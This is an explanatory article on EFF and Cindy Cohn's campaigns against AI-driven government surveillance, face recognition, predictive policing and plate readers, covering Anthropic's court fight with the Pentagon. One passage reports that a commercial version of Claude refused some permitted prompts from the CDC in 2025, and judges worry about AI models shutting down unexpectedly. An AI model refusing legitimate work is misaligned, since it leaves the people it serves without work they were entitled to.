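# Cindy Cohn and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on AI-powered government surveillance and face recognition

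## Who is Cindy Cohn, and what does she say AI changes about government surveillance?

Cindy Cohn is an American civil liberties lawyer who was executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, from 2015 until mid-2026. EFF's founders in 1990 included John Gilmore, Mitch Kapor and John Perry Barlow. The group litigates and campaigns over privacy, free expression and the freedom to build technology. Much of its work under Cohn concerned the tools governments use to watch people: face recognition, crime-forecasting software, cameras that log license plates and, most recently, general-purpose AI models that can sift any personal data an agency already holds.

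Cohn came to EFF through a lawsuit, a story she tells in *Cindy Cohn on How to Sustain the Fight Against Authoritarianism* (Hendrix, 2026), a Tech Policy Press podcast interview. In the early 1990s she was a junior lawyer at a small firm in San Mateo, California. Gilmore phoned her about Dan Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish a short encryption program online. US export rules listed software that keeps messages secret as a munition, along with tanks and surface-to-air missiles. Bernstein faced prison as an arms dealer if he published without a license, and the government was not granting licenses to people like him. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, Cohn argued that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The courts agreed, and the government reduced the requirement to something like an emailed notice, a result she calls "as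 close to a clean win as we had".

She then served as EFF's legal director and general counsel from 2000 to 2015, when it sued over mass spying by the National Security Agency (NSA), before leading the organization. MIT Press published her memoir, *Privacy's Defender*, in March 2026. It covers the encryption fights, FBI gag orders and surveillance after September 11, 2001. She had already announced that she would leave EFF. She told Hendrix that after 25 years other people should get a turn, and that she did not think she was "done suing the government yet". Nicole Ozer succeeded her in mid-2026. Staff lawyers and analysts write most of what EFF publishes, so an EFF position is not necessarily a statement by Cohn.

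EFF has about 125 employees, a mix of lawyers, activists and technologists. The lawyers favor what Cohn calls impact cases, where a win changes the law for everyone, and they try to find outside counsel for the other people who ask for help. Where EFF is not a party to a lawsuit, it often files an amicus brief, a written argument from an outsider to the case. Staff also send public records requests to police departments, draft model laws and back local campaigns for city ordinances. EFF's long-running Atlas of Surveillance maps surveillance equipment across the country. It began along the southern border because, Cohn says, tools are tested there before they spread everywhere else. Members' donations pay for most of this work. Corporate sponsors supply less than five percent of the group's funds, according to written testimony to Congress by Matthew Guariglia, a senior policy analyst at EFF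 (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). The corporate share is relevant because EFF has taken an AI company's side in court.

### From phone records to AI

Cohn's argument about AI grew out of the NSA cases. It starts from a distinction in US law that predates the internet. The Fourth Amendment fully protects the content of a message, meaning what people write or say, so the government needs a warrant from a judge to get it. Metadata, meaning who contacted whom, when, how often and from where, mostly has no such protection. Under a doctrine from the 1970s, information that a person gives to a third party, such as a bank or an internet provider, also gets weaker protection. Yet investigators can get nearly everything they want from metadata. When Hendrix quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, as saying "We kill people based on metadata," Cohn replied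 that this was absolutely true.

Starting in 2006, EFF sued over three NSA programs: one tapped the internet backbone, one collected internet metadata in bulk, and one collected telephone records in bulk. Such records let the government do what the NSA calls contact chaining, which means listing everyone a suspect talked to, then everyone those people talked to, and so on. Cohn says the chains went out to three hops. If each person has 100 contacts and none overlap, one suspect leads to 100 people at the first hop, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. In Cohn's own example, a terrorist once ordered from a pizza parlor, and everyone else who phoned it ended up on the government's list.

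Secrecy made this surveillance very hard to challenge in court. A lawsuit needs admissible evidence, and for four years after the September 11 attacks EFF had only "bits and pieces". In December 2005, the *New York Times* published a story on the spying that it had held for more than a year. About a month later, a whistleblower named Mark Klein brought EFF schematics of how part of the system worked. Without the story and the schematics, EFF would have had little to put before a judge. Even with them, Cohn describes the outcome as chipping away. She says the programs "all needed to be stopped cold", but EFF got a larger role for the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance and, in theory, better congressional oversight.

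Cohn says AI lets the government do far more with its bulk data than it could after 2001, when it was limited to "rudimentary contact chaining." Guariglia made a similar point. Before smartphones, following one person took a great deal of labor, and nobody could reconstruct where that person had been a year earlier. The expense of surveillance provided much of the protection that people credited to the law. Phones and data brokers removed the labor of collecting data, and AI removes the labor of analyzing it. His example is a language model that infers a person's tie to a particular mosque from visits to its website, engagement with its social media posts and a phone's location during services. None of these is especially revealing alone, and an analyst doesn't need probable cause to combine them.

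This is why Cohn worries about data moving between agencies. She objects to President Trump's executive order against "data silos", which tells agencies to share what they hold, because people gave the tax office honest answers on the understanding that the answers would stay there. She borrows the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" from Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's documents in 2013, to describe a surveillance system that one government builds and the next can switch on. She sees privacy as a check on power, not "a tarp you put over your head before you do something illegal".

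It is harder to establish how much of this has already happened. The mosque example is hypothetical. In March 2026, the nearest real case Cohn offered was a Palantir tool that, according to reports of court testimony in Oregon, draws on Medicaid records "in some way" to help immigration agents decide where to raid. There is firmer evidence that agencies are buying personal data. In a post of March 3, 2026, EFF listed purchases of online advertising data by Customs and Border Protection, and a tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement that maps millions of people's devices from purchased phone data. What the agencies do with this data using AI is mostly hidden from the public, and EFF faced the same problem with the NSA before Klein came forward.

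Guariglia also worries that AI systems invent things and misread their inputs, and that officials short of time approve the output without checking it. This is in slight tension with the first worry, which is that AI can produce an accurate picture of someone's private life. Secrecy makes both dangers worse because the person affected cannot see the data, the method or the mistake.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

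This argument became concrete in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

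The dispute is mostly about the word "lawful". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The government can legally buy Americans' location data and other personal information in bulk and analyze it. A clause that permits all lawful uses therefore permits much of what Cohn and Guariglia warn about.

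On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

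EFF first responded in its March 3 post, *Privacy Protections Shouldn't Depend On the Decisions of a Few Powerful People*. It welcomed Anthropic's refusal but complained that "the state of your privacy is being decided by contract negotiations" between two parties with poor records on civil liberties. EFF argued that Congress and the courts should set limits on surveillance, and it quoted an interview in which Amodei had said much the same about Congress.

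Anthropic sued on March 9, in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. EFF joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the libertarian Cato Institute, the industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association in amicus briefs supporting the company in both cases. In a second post, *The Government Must Not Force Companies to Participate in AI-powered Surveillance*, EFF connected this position to its first post, arguing that as long as Congress does nothing, companies must at least be free to refuse without punishment.

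The groups set out their legal theory again in FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in San Francisco on June 17. They make two independent arguments. First, people at Anthropic chose what Claude will and will not produce, those choices are expression, and a demand to remove the safeguards is a demand to express something else. Second, whatever one thinks about AI output, the government punished Anthropic for its public statements, and officials boasted of doing so. The first argument closely resembles the one Cohn made for Bernstein thirty years earlier, although the groups relied on newer cases such as *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and did not cite hers.

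The second part has done better in court. On March 26 Lin granted a preliminary injunction, calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On August 27 she gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims, again finding retaliation, along with a denial of due process and a breach of the procurement statute. By then the government had retreated from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery. Lin found that the company has no such access, cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model and cannot technically enforce its usage policy. She also noted that officials had kept negotiating after the designation and had written that "we are very close here", which would be odd if they suspected the company of sabotage.

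The five groups called the Pentagon's conduct a "temper tantrum", but the government had reasons for its position. Hegseth argued that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful military operations, and Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital vendor reserves control over lawful uses. A loosely similar problem arose in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix the problem and Lin saw no malice in it, but a refusal during a military operation would be more serious.

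Those concerns persuaded the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In April it declined to suspend the designation under the second statute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military procurement "during an active military conflict". On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", and that the majority rejected the retaliation claim Lin had accepted a month earlier.

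Lin has the stronger argument on the narrow question of sabotage, since the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao suggested at the May hearing that sabotage might not be necessary, and that an unpredictable technology and a loss of trust in the vendor could be enough. Almost any AI company could fail that test if a defense secretary turned against it. Anthropic made a similar complaint on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

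The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not limit surveillance. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who never raised such concerns. The lawsuit protects a company's right to refuse, but the next company may agree. Later events have supported EFF's March 3 post on this point.

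### What EFF asked of Congress

Guariglia made that point to a House homeland security subcommittee on June 4, 2026, at a hearing on AI and critical infrastructure. He opened by saying that EFF opposes using generative AI for mass government surveillance, and called this the baseline for his other recommendations.

Some of his requests fit the hearing's subject. He wanted the government to disclose the software flaws it discovers instead of keeping them for spying. Different people often find the same flaw independently, and he argued that this will happen more often as AI makes flaws easier to find. A secret flaw will then become less useful to the agency that holds it and more dangerous to everyone else. The NSA had already kept flaws such as EternalBlue for its own use, and hostile states and criminals later exploited them. He also asked for money to update old government systems faster,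 and for a statute on classified information that would end the executive branch's sole control over what stays secret.

Guariglia opposed regulating AI developers, arguing that companies should be able to release new models without asking permission and that government limits on which models they may publish are "neither appropriate nor necessary". He wanted to restrict how the government buys and uses AI instead. This is consistent with EFF's history since Bernstein, which challenged the need for a license to publish software. His position also depends on the claim that hardening government systems is enough to deal with the new security risks, which he stated confidently but gave little evidence for.

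He asked for two immediate steps on surveillance. One was reform of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA compels companies to hand over communications. The FBI has searched that material, without a warrant, for information about at least several thousand Americans. The other was the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would forbid the government to buy personal data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed the bill in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate stopped it. If it had become law, the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" would have covered much less. The bill would not have covered the tax and Medicaid records that Cohn talked about in March, because the government did not have to buy those.

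## Why does EFF want government face recognition banned, and what have the bans done?

Face recognition relies largely on pictures the government already has, such as mugshots and driver's license photos. EFF backs a bill that would make agencies get a warrant for personal data they now buy, but it wants them to stop using face recognition altogether. In 2024, Cohn and her colleague Jason Kelley interviewed the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill about face recognition for a podcast, which EFF announced in its *About Face (Recognition)* newsletter.

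EFF argues that government face recognition should be banned because it makes mistakes, and makes more of them with some groups than with others. It also argues that even a perfectly accurate system would end anonymity in public and deter people from protesting.

### How a search works

Face recognition software turns a photo of a face into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the software so that photos of the same person produce more similar templates than photos of different people. The software then scores how similar two templates are. A phone makes one such comparison to check whether a face is its owner's. In a one-to-many search, police compare one face, called the probe, with a database to identify the person.

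The operator's settings determine what the software then reports. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these systems, distinguishes two cases. In the first, the operator sets a threshold, and the software reports only faces that score above it. Slides from NIST give aircraft boarding as an example, since false matches must be rare there and staff seldom step in. In the second, which is usual in police investigations, the threshold is zero. The software returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring faces in the database, and an officer decides whether any of them is the suspect. If the culprit is not in the database, the search still produces candidates, all of them innocent people who look somewhat like the culprit.

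Face recognition match scores are easy to misread. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, spent a night in jail in 2024 after a search that, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, returned a "93 percent match". That number measures how similar two face templates are, not the chance that Dillon was the suspect, which also depends on how many other people in the database look like the person in the searched photo.

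Face recognition with a low error rate can still produce more false alarms than true matches. Suppose cameras at a stadium check 50,000 people against a watchlist, and 10 of them are on it. The software spots 9 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, which makes about 50 false alarms. Only about 15 percent of the 59 alerts police receive are right. Software with a tenth of the false alarms would give 5 wrong alerts and 9 right ones. But even then, false alarms would outnumber true matches if only one wanted person came.

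Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search of 1.6 million mugshots yields 1.6 false matches on average, and a search of 200 million photos yields 200. An agency can raise the match threshold to compensate, but then it will miss more of the people it is looking for.

### How often the systems err

EFF made its fullest case in its *Comments on the Preparation of the Report on the Civil Rights Implications* (2024), addressed to the US Commission on Civil Rights. It argued that errors enter at every step. Police pick a blurry frame from a video, and many departments have no quality standard for the image they search with. Some edit the photo, which changes the template the software compares. The database may hold old or poor pictures. NIST's tests are voluntary and often use clear frontal images unlike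 surveillance footage.

EFF's evidence for unequal errors came mainly from NIST's 2019 study. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reported that one-to-many searches of an FBI mugshot database gave more false positives for Black women. But this did not hold for every algorithm, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. The industry's trade group, the Security Industry Association, stressed that part of the study in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, pointing to six suppliers whose differences in false positives NIST had called "undetectable".

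The software has improved since then. In July 2024 one of the best algorithms in NIST's one-to-many test missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it ranked first in most scenarios of the latest round. A ranking doesn't show how often the software errs, but the trade press also reports that demographic gaps have narrowed. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes them as "very low" for the top-ranked algorithms. Campaigners have been slow to adjust. In September 2026 members of Congress still said that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black, Brown and Asian people than white men, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces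 bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). That figure comes from the worst results in the 2019 tests.

Police searches may be less accurate than these results suggest. NIST warned in 2020 that its low error rates came mostly from "excellent" mugshots, which an attendant took of cooperative subjects. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page says that failures to match depend strongly on image quality. Slides by Patrick Grother of NIST show "broad durable gains" through 2026 but list the use of legacy algorithms as a risk, because an agency may still be running software it bought years ago. The Florida system that picked out Dillon runs algorithms from Idemia, the vendor that now tops the rankings. Idemia's newest product might not have made the same mistake, but a grainy photo from a restaurant camera is much harder to match than a mugshot.

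Known wrongful arrests from face recognition have risen even as the software has improved. In April 2024, EFF could name seven people, six of them Black. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) put the number at eight or more in January 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, counted 15 by June 2026 in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). A Kentucky case probably makes it 16, since Kentucky is not among the ten states on the ACLU's list. Nobody knows how many searches police ran in that time, so these cases do not give an error rate. The count is also a minimum, because police seldom have to disclose that they used the software, and it leaves out people who plead guilty.

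Police often say that a match is only a lead that officers must confirm, but Dillon's case shows how confirmation can fail. After the search, police put his photo in a lineup, and a restaurant employee picked him out. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, so he was bound to stand out among randomly chosen strangers, and the lineup mostly repeated the software's mistake. Police also had evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect, which the ACLU says they kept from the judge. An employee had called the suspect a "regular", but Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of license plate cameras found no trace of his car nearby.

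In the Kentucky case, a detective in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. According to the complaint, the department's existing policy was that a match alone could not establish identity. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit proceed and held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing. If other courts follow Meredith, some of these arrests will be illegal even without a ban on the software. The ruling may not help someone like Dillon, whose accusers also had a witness.

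### Why accuracy is not enough for EFF

Strangers on the street can see a person's face, but they normally can't learn the person's name from it. EFF argues that face recognition removes this protection and that people can do little to get it back. They can leave a phone at home or change a password, but they cannot change their faces. A network of cameras could record where they go and whom they meet, and a leak of their face images would be permanent. Thieves took the face images of about 184,000 travelers from a contractor for Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

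In discussing protest, EFF's 2024 comments cite research on self-censorship under surveillance, including one study of Wikipedia use and another of Facebook after the NSA revelations. Neither study tested face recognition, so applying them to street protests is an inference, though a reasonable one. EFF has more direct evidence that police use the technology on protesters, including examples from the Black Lives Matter protests involving the US Park Police, the Postal Inspection Service and police in New York, Pittsburgh and Miami. Some of these searches were for people accused of crimes, such as a protester near the White House accused of assault, but others, in South Florida, were for peaceful protesters.

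More accurate software would not answer this objection. A system that correctly names everyone in a crowd is more useful to an official who wants a list of protesters than one that misidentifies a tenth of them. EFF says accuracy would not end unequal treatment either, because police put more cameras in neighborhoods of color and so search those residents more often. India McKinney, EFF's director of federal affairs, therefore calls government face surveillance harmful "even under strict regulations or if the technology was 100% accurate", in a statement printed in the Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026).

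### A different rule for private use

EFF does not want to ban private face recognition. It argued in a post that police have an unmatched power to use force and take away people's liberty, and that face recognition amplifies that power. Private uses vary much more. People unlock their phones with it, and critics have used it to expose its flaws. A ban on private use would have outlawed a 2018 test in which the ACLU ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's software. The software wrongly matched some members to arrest photos, including Senator Edward Markey, who has since introduced several bills against government face recognition.

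EFF wants a law that requires companies to get written opt-in consent before they collect a faceprint. The law would also forbid the sale of faceprints, limit how long companies keep them and stop companies from charging more to people who refuse. People could sue companies that break it. The model is a 2008 Illinois law. Facebook agreed to pay users $650 million to settle a lawsuit brought under that law over its photo-tagging feature.

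For a shop, requiring written consent would be close to a ban, because the shop can't get it from everyone who walks in. The rule makes a bigger difference to researchers and activists. It also leaves a possible loophole, since police who are banned from using face recognition could buy the results from a company. Clearview AI, which has made faceprints of billions of people without their consent, sells searches to police. EFF wants bans to cover any information an agency gets from someone else's system.

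### The local bans

San Francisco passed the first city ban in May 2019, with EFF's support. EFF then argued for bans before the councils of Somerville, Massachusetts (adopted in June 2019), Oakland (July), Berkeley (October), Brookline (December), Boston (June 2020) and Portland, Oregon (September 2020). In Boston, EFF got the council to narrow a clause on event permits so that activists could still demonstrate the technology in a park. In Portland, it supported the ban on city use but not a second ordinance banning private use in shops and restaurants.

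EFF began its About Face campaign in 2019 to spread bans on government use of face recognition. The campaign offers residents a model ban, a library of existing ordinances and help preparing for meetings with officials. EFF's organizers also work with local groups and speak at council hearings. EFF has since asked for a ban in the European Union too.

In 2019, EFF also helped pass California's AB 1215, which stopped police from using face recognition with body cameras for three years. Massachusetts chose to regulate face recognition in December 2020, and Nathan Sheard, then EFF's organizing director, told a state commission that regulation was not enough. In EFF's *Public Comment on Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), Sheard objected that the law covered only police and left schools, parks and hospitals free to scan faces. Sheard wanted any resident to be able to sue,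 because people can rarely prove that a camera has scanned them.

Several of these laws did not last. California let AB 1215 expire at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned predictive policing and face recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 the council let police use face recognition again for violent crimes. In 2021, Virginia stopped local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, but it reversed that decision in 2022.

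Police also got around bans that remained in force. In May 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring departments to run searches for them. San Francisco's police made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match. A department spokesman said the requests broke the city's ordinance, but the city imposed no penalty. Austin's police received results from at least 13 searches. These are small numbers for two large cities over several years, so the bans may well have prevented many searches. But the requests became known only through police records, and a right to sue is of little use to someone who never learns of the search.

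In 2022, Reuters counted about two dozen state and local governments that had restricted face recognition between 2019 and 2021. That total includes partial limits and laws that have since lapsed, and there is no official national register to show how many full bans remain.

### Immigration agents

A city ban binds the city's own departments but not federal agents, who now scan faces on American streets. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and CBP use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Cox (2026) explains in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that when an agent points the phone at someone, the app searches government databases and returns biographical details and any deportation order. The privacy group EPIC (2026) says ICE lets nobody opt out and keeps the data for 15 years.

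By February 2026, agents had scanned faces about 100,000 times, according to the *Wall Street Journal* (cited in EFF, 2026). If one scan in 1,000 named the wrong person, that would be about 100 misidentifications. Known cases include a woman whom the app misidentified and a US citizen whom agents scanned. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write that the app was integral to an operation in Minnesota in early 2026, in which agents made 4,000 arrests by the city of Minneapolis's estimate. It is unclear how many of those arrests began with a scan.

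ICE also plans to give a second app to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, according to a document Cox obtained. The app would search hundreds of millions of images to check a person's immigration status. This reverses the usual workaround, because a federal agency would bring face recognition to local officers, whose own departments may never have bought it.

In February 2026 EFF endorsed a federal bill, the *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*. The Senate text would forbid immigration officers, and local police whom ICE has deputized, to use face recognition in the United States or to use results from anyone else's system. Agencies would have 30 days to delete what they had collected, courts could not admit it as evidence against anyone, and people could sue the federal government for damages.

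The bill has not become law. The tracking page *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (wtfvote.us, 2026) lists its referral to the Senate homeland security committee on February 4 as the latest action. In September, after Ozer had taken over from Cohn, EFF backed a broader bill reintroduced by Markey and others. It would bar all federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress passed a law allowing it, and would tie some police grants to similar local bans. Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in January 2027.

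### The case against a ban

In November 2021, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors new technology, criticized EFF for opposing the use of face recognition to identify people who rioted at the US Capitol that January. EFF took this position even though its lawyer Adam Schwartz called the attack "one of the most extreme crimes in our lifetime". ITIF's *Should Law Enforcement Use Facial Recognition to Identify Capitol Insurrectionists* argued that searching a photo database by computer is only a faster version of what an officer could do by hand, and so does no significant harm to privacy. By then police had arrested over 675 people, some with the help of face recognition, but many rioters remained unidentified.

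ITIF also accused EFF of misdirection, because EFF had said that police had other ways to find the rioters but opposed several of those as well. It had fought warrants that make Google list every phone in an area, and it campaigned to restrict license plate readers. The criticism is fair. If EFF got everything it wanted, investigators would lose several fast methods at once and fail to solve some crimes that they otherwise could. New Orleans police made a similar argument, citing violent crime, when they asked the council to relax its ban.

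EFF argues that face recognition is dangerous because it is fast. An officer who has to compare photos by hand will do it for a serious crime but not for everyone at a rally, and software removes that limit. ITIF calls this a slippery slope argument, but the protest cases show that some police departments were already using face recognition on protesters before the Capitol riot.

Neither side's argument rules out a narrower law, such as one that allows searches for suspects in serious violent crimes, requires a warrant and independent evidence before an arrest, and bans scanning crowds. That law would meet much of ITIF's objection and prevent many wrongful arrests. But it would depend on police following it, and according to Osorio's complaint, the detective in Florence ignored a similar rule from his own department.

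## What does EFF object to in predictive policing and license plate readers?

EFF wants cities to ban face recognition and predictive policing, which uses software to forecast from past data where crime will happen or who will be involved. EFF argues that these forecasts mostly reflect where police have already been looking. It objects to automated license plate readers (ALPRs) even though they usually record a car's location correctly, because it thinks the government shouldn't have that record for every driver.

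### Forecasting places and people

Place-based prediction relies on the tendency of some crimes to cluster. As The Economist explained, a burglary in a quiet neighborhood raises the risk for nearby homes, and the risk fades if no more burglaries follow. Santa Cruz, California, which adopted a predictive program in 2011, divided parts of the city into blocks 500 feet square and had software pick those where crime was most likely.

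Person-based prediction gives individuals a risk score, which can be based on age, suspected gang membership and how often they have been the victim or alleged perpetrator of a crime. EFF described both kinds of prediction in its 2020 post *Technology Can't Predict Crime, It Can Only Weaponize Proximity to Policing*. Its worst example came from Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's program sent deputies to a 15-year-old's home 21 times in five months after he was arrested for stealing bicycles. On visits like these, deputies fined one mother $2,500 over chickens in her backyard and arrested a father after seeing a 17-year-old smoking. Each incident made another visit more likely.

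Place-based software can produce a similar feedback loop. Suppose neighborhoods A and B have the same amount of crime, and residents of each report 20 offenses a month. The department has ten patrol cars, and the officers in each car record five more offenses a month that nobody would have reported. Out of habit, the department sends six cars to A and four to B, so it records 50 offenses in A and 40 in B. The software ranks A as riskier, and the department moves a car there from B. The next month it records 55 offenses in A and 35 in B, and after another move, 60 and 30. After four moves, A has all ten cars and the counts are 70 and 20, although crime hasn't changed in either neighborhood.

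This result depends on how the department responds. If it divided its cars in proportion to recorded crime, A's share would fall from 6 cars to about 5.6 the next month and then drift back toward 5, because the residents' reports are equal. Software that counted only residents' reports would rank A and B equally from the start. The loop is hardest to break for offenses that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession.

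EFF cites two studies. In one, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group ran a prediction algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to low-income communities of color, although public health data showed that drug users were distributed differently. No department used this simulation to direct patrols. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined real forecasts by PredPol, then the best-known vendor, and found more of them in areas with fewer white residents. But its reporters could not determine how much time officers spent in those areas. The disparity could reflect real differences in reported crime, though EFF points out that some communities call the police more readily than others.

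In June 2020, Santa Cruz became the first US city to ban predictive policing, by a unanimous council vote. The ordinance covers software that predicts "information or trends about crime", including its location and frequency, which is broad enough to include a forecast of next year's burglaries that nobody uses to direct patrols. EFF urged other cities to pass bans too. By contrast, the EU's AI Act bans only some predictions about individuals.

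### Does the software work?

The title of EFF's piece states that technology cannot predict crime. The best evidence against that claim is a Los Angeles trial described in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015). In three police divisions, researchers randomly chose each day whether officers received a map from predictive software or one from a crime analyst. Across this trial and a comparison in Kent, England, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the areas marked by the software as in those marked by analysts. In Los Angeles, patrols guided by the software were associated with a 7.4 percent drop in crime at average patrol levels, while patrols guided by analysts had no significant effect.

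The comparison of forecasts is good evidence because the same places received both kinds of map. The 7.4 percent figure is weaker evidence because it relates crime to the time officers spent in the boxes, and the trial didn't assign that time at random. Several of the researchers also had a stake in PredPol. Outperforming an analyst is a modest achievement when both miss most crime. The Economist reported that during one four-month period in Kent, 8.5 percent of street crime fell inside PredPol's boxes, compared with 5 percent for the analysts.

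*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), a study by the research organization RAND, compared three police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, that used forecasts of property crime with three that did not, over seven months in 2012. Crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with forecasts. However, the trial included so few districts that it could have missed a moderate effect, and commanders did not carry out the plan consistently.

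The Markup returned to the subject in 2023, examining 23,631 forecasts that PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a percent, matched a later reported crime of the predicted type. Serious crime is rare in any one small box during a single shift, so even a useful forecast would usually fail. A fair test would compare the boxes with others chosen at random or by an analyst, as the Los Angeles trial did. The Plainfield results do show how little an officer learns from being sent to a box, and the police there said they had rarely used the forecasts.

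EFF is therefore wrong that the software cannot predict crime at all, but right that the benefits are small and uncertain. Researchers have tested its concern about bias less. A follow-up to the Los Angeles trial by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between software days and analyst days. That suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have had the same bias.

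Police have dropped several of the products EFF criticized. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, Chicago retired its list of high-risk people at about the same time, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and sells its own patrol-planning tool, ResourceRouter. Place-based forecasting is still sold as one feature of larger police software packages, which makes it harder to count the departments that use it.

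### How plate readers work

A plate reader photographs every passing car, and software turns the plate into text and stores it with the place, date and time. Police mount the cameras on poles, overpasses, trailers and patrol cars.

License plate readers compare each plate with a hot list of stolen or wanted vehicles and alert officers when they find a match. Officers can also search the stored records later to learn where a car has been, even if nobody suspected the driver of anything at the time. Only these later searches require a long-term record of innocent drivers.

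Flock Safety, the leading supplier, lets police departments share their records, so an officer in one state can look up a car's movements in another. More than 5,000 police departments in 49 states use Flock's cameras, according to EFF (2026).

AI lets police search the stored images by more than the plate. According to the ACLU, Flock's software catalogs a car's make, model, color, bumper stickers and scratches. Police can look for a white pickup with a ladder on the roof when a witness missed the plate, but they could just as easily look for cars with a particular political sticker. Schwartz and Alajaji (2026) argue in *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* that AI and data sharing together have turned separate local cameras into a national tracking network.

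In 2025 EFF objected to Flock's plan for "distress detection", in which the company's gunshot-detecting microphones would also listen for human voices in distress. Flock dropped the feature in July 2026.

### What EFF found in the records

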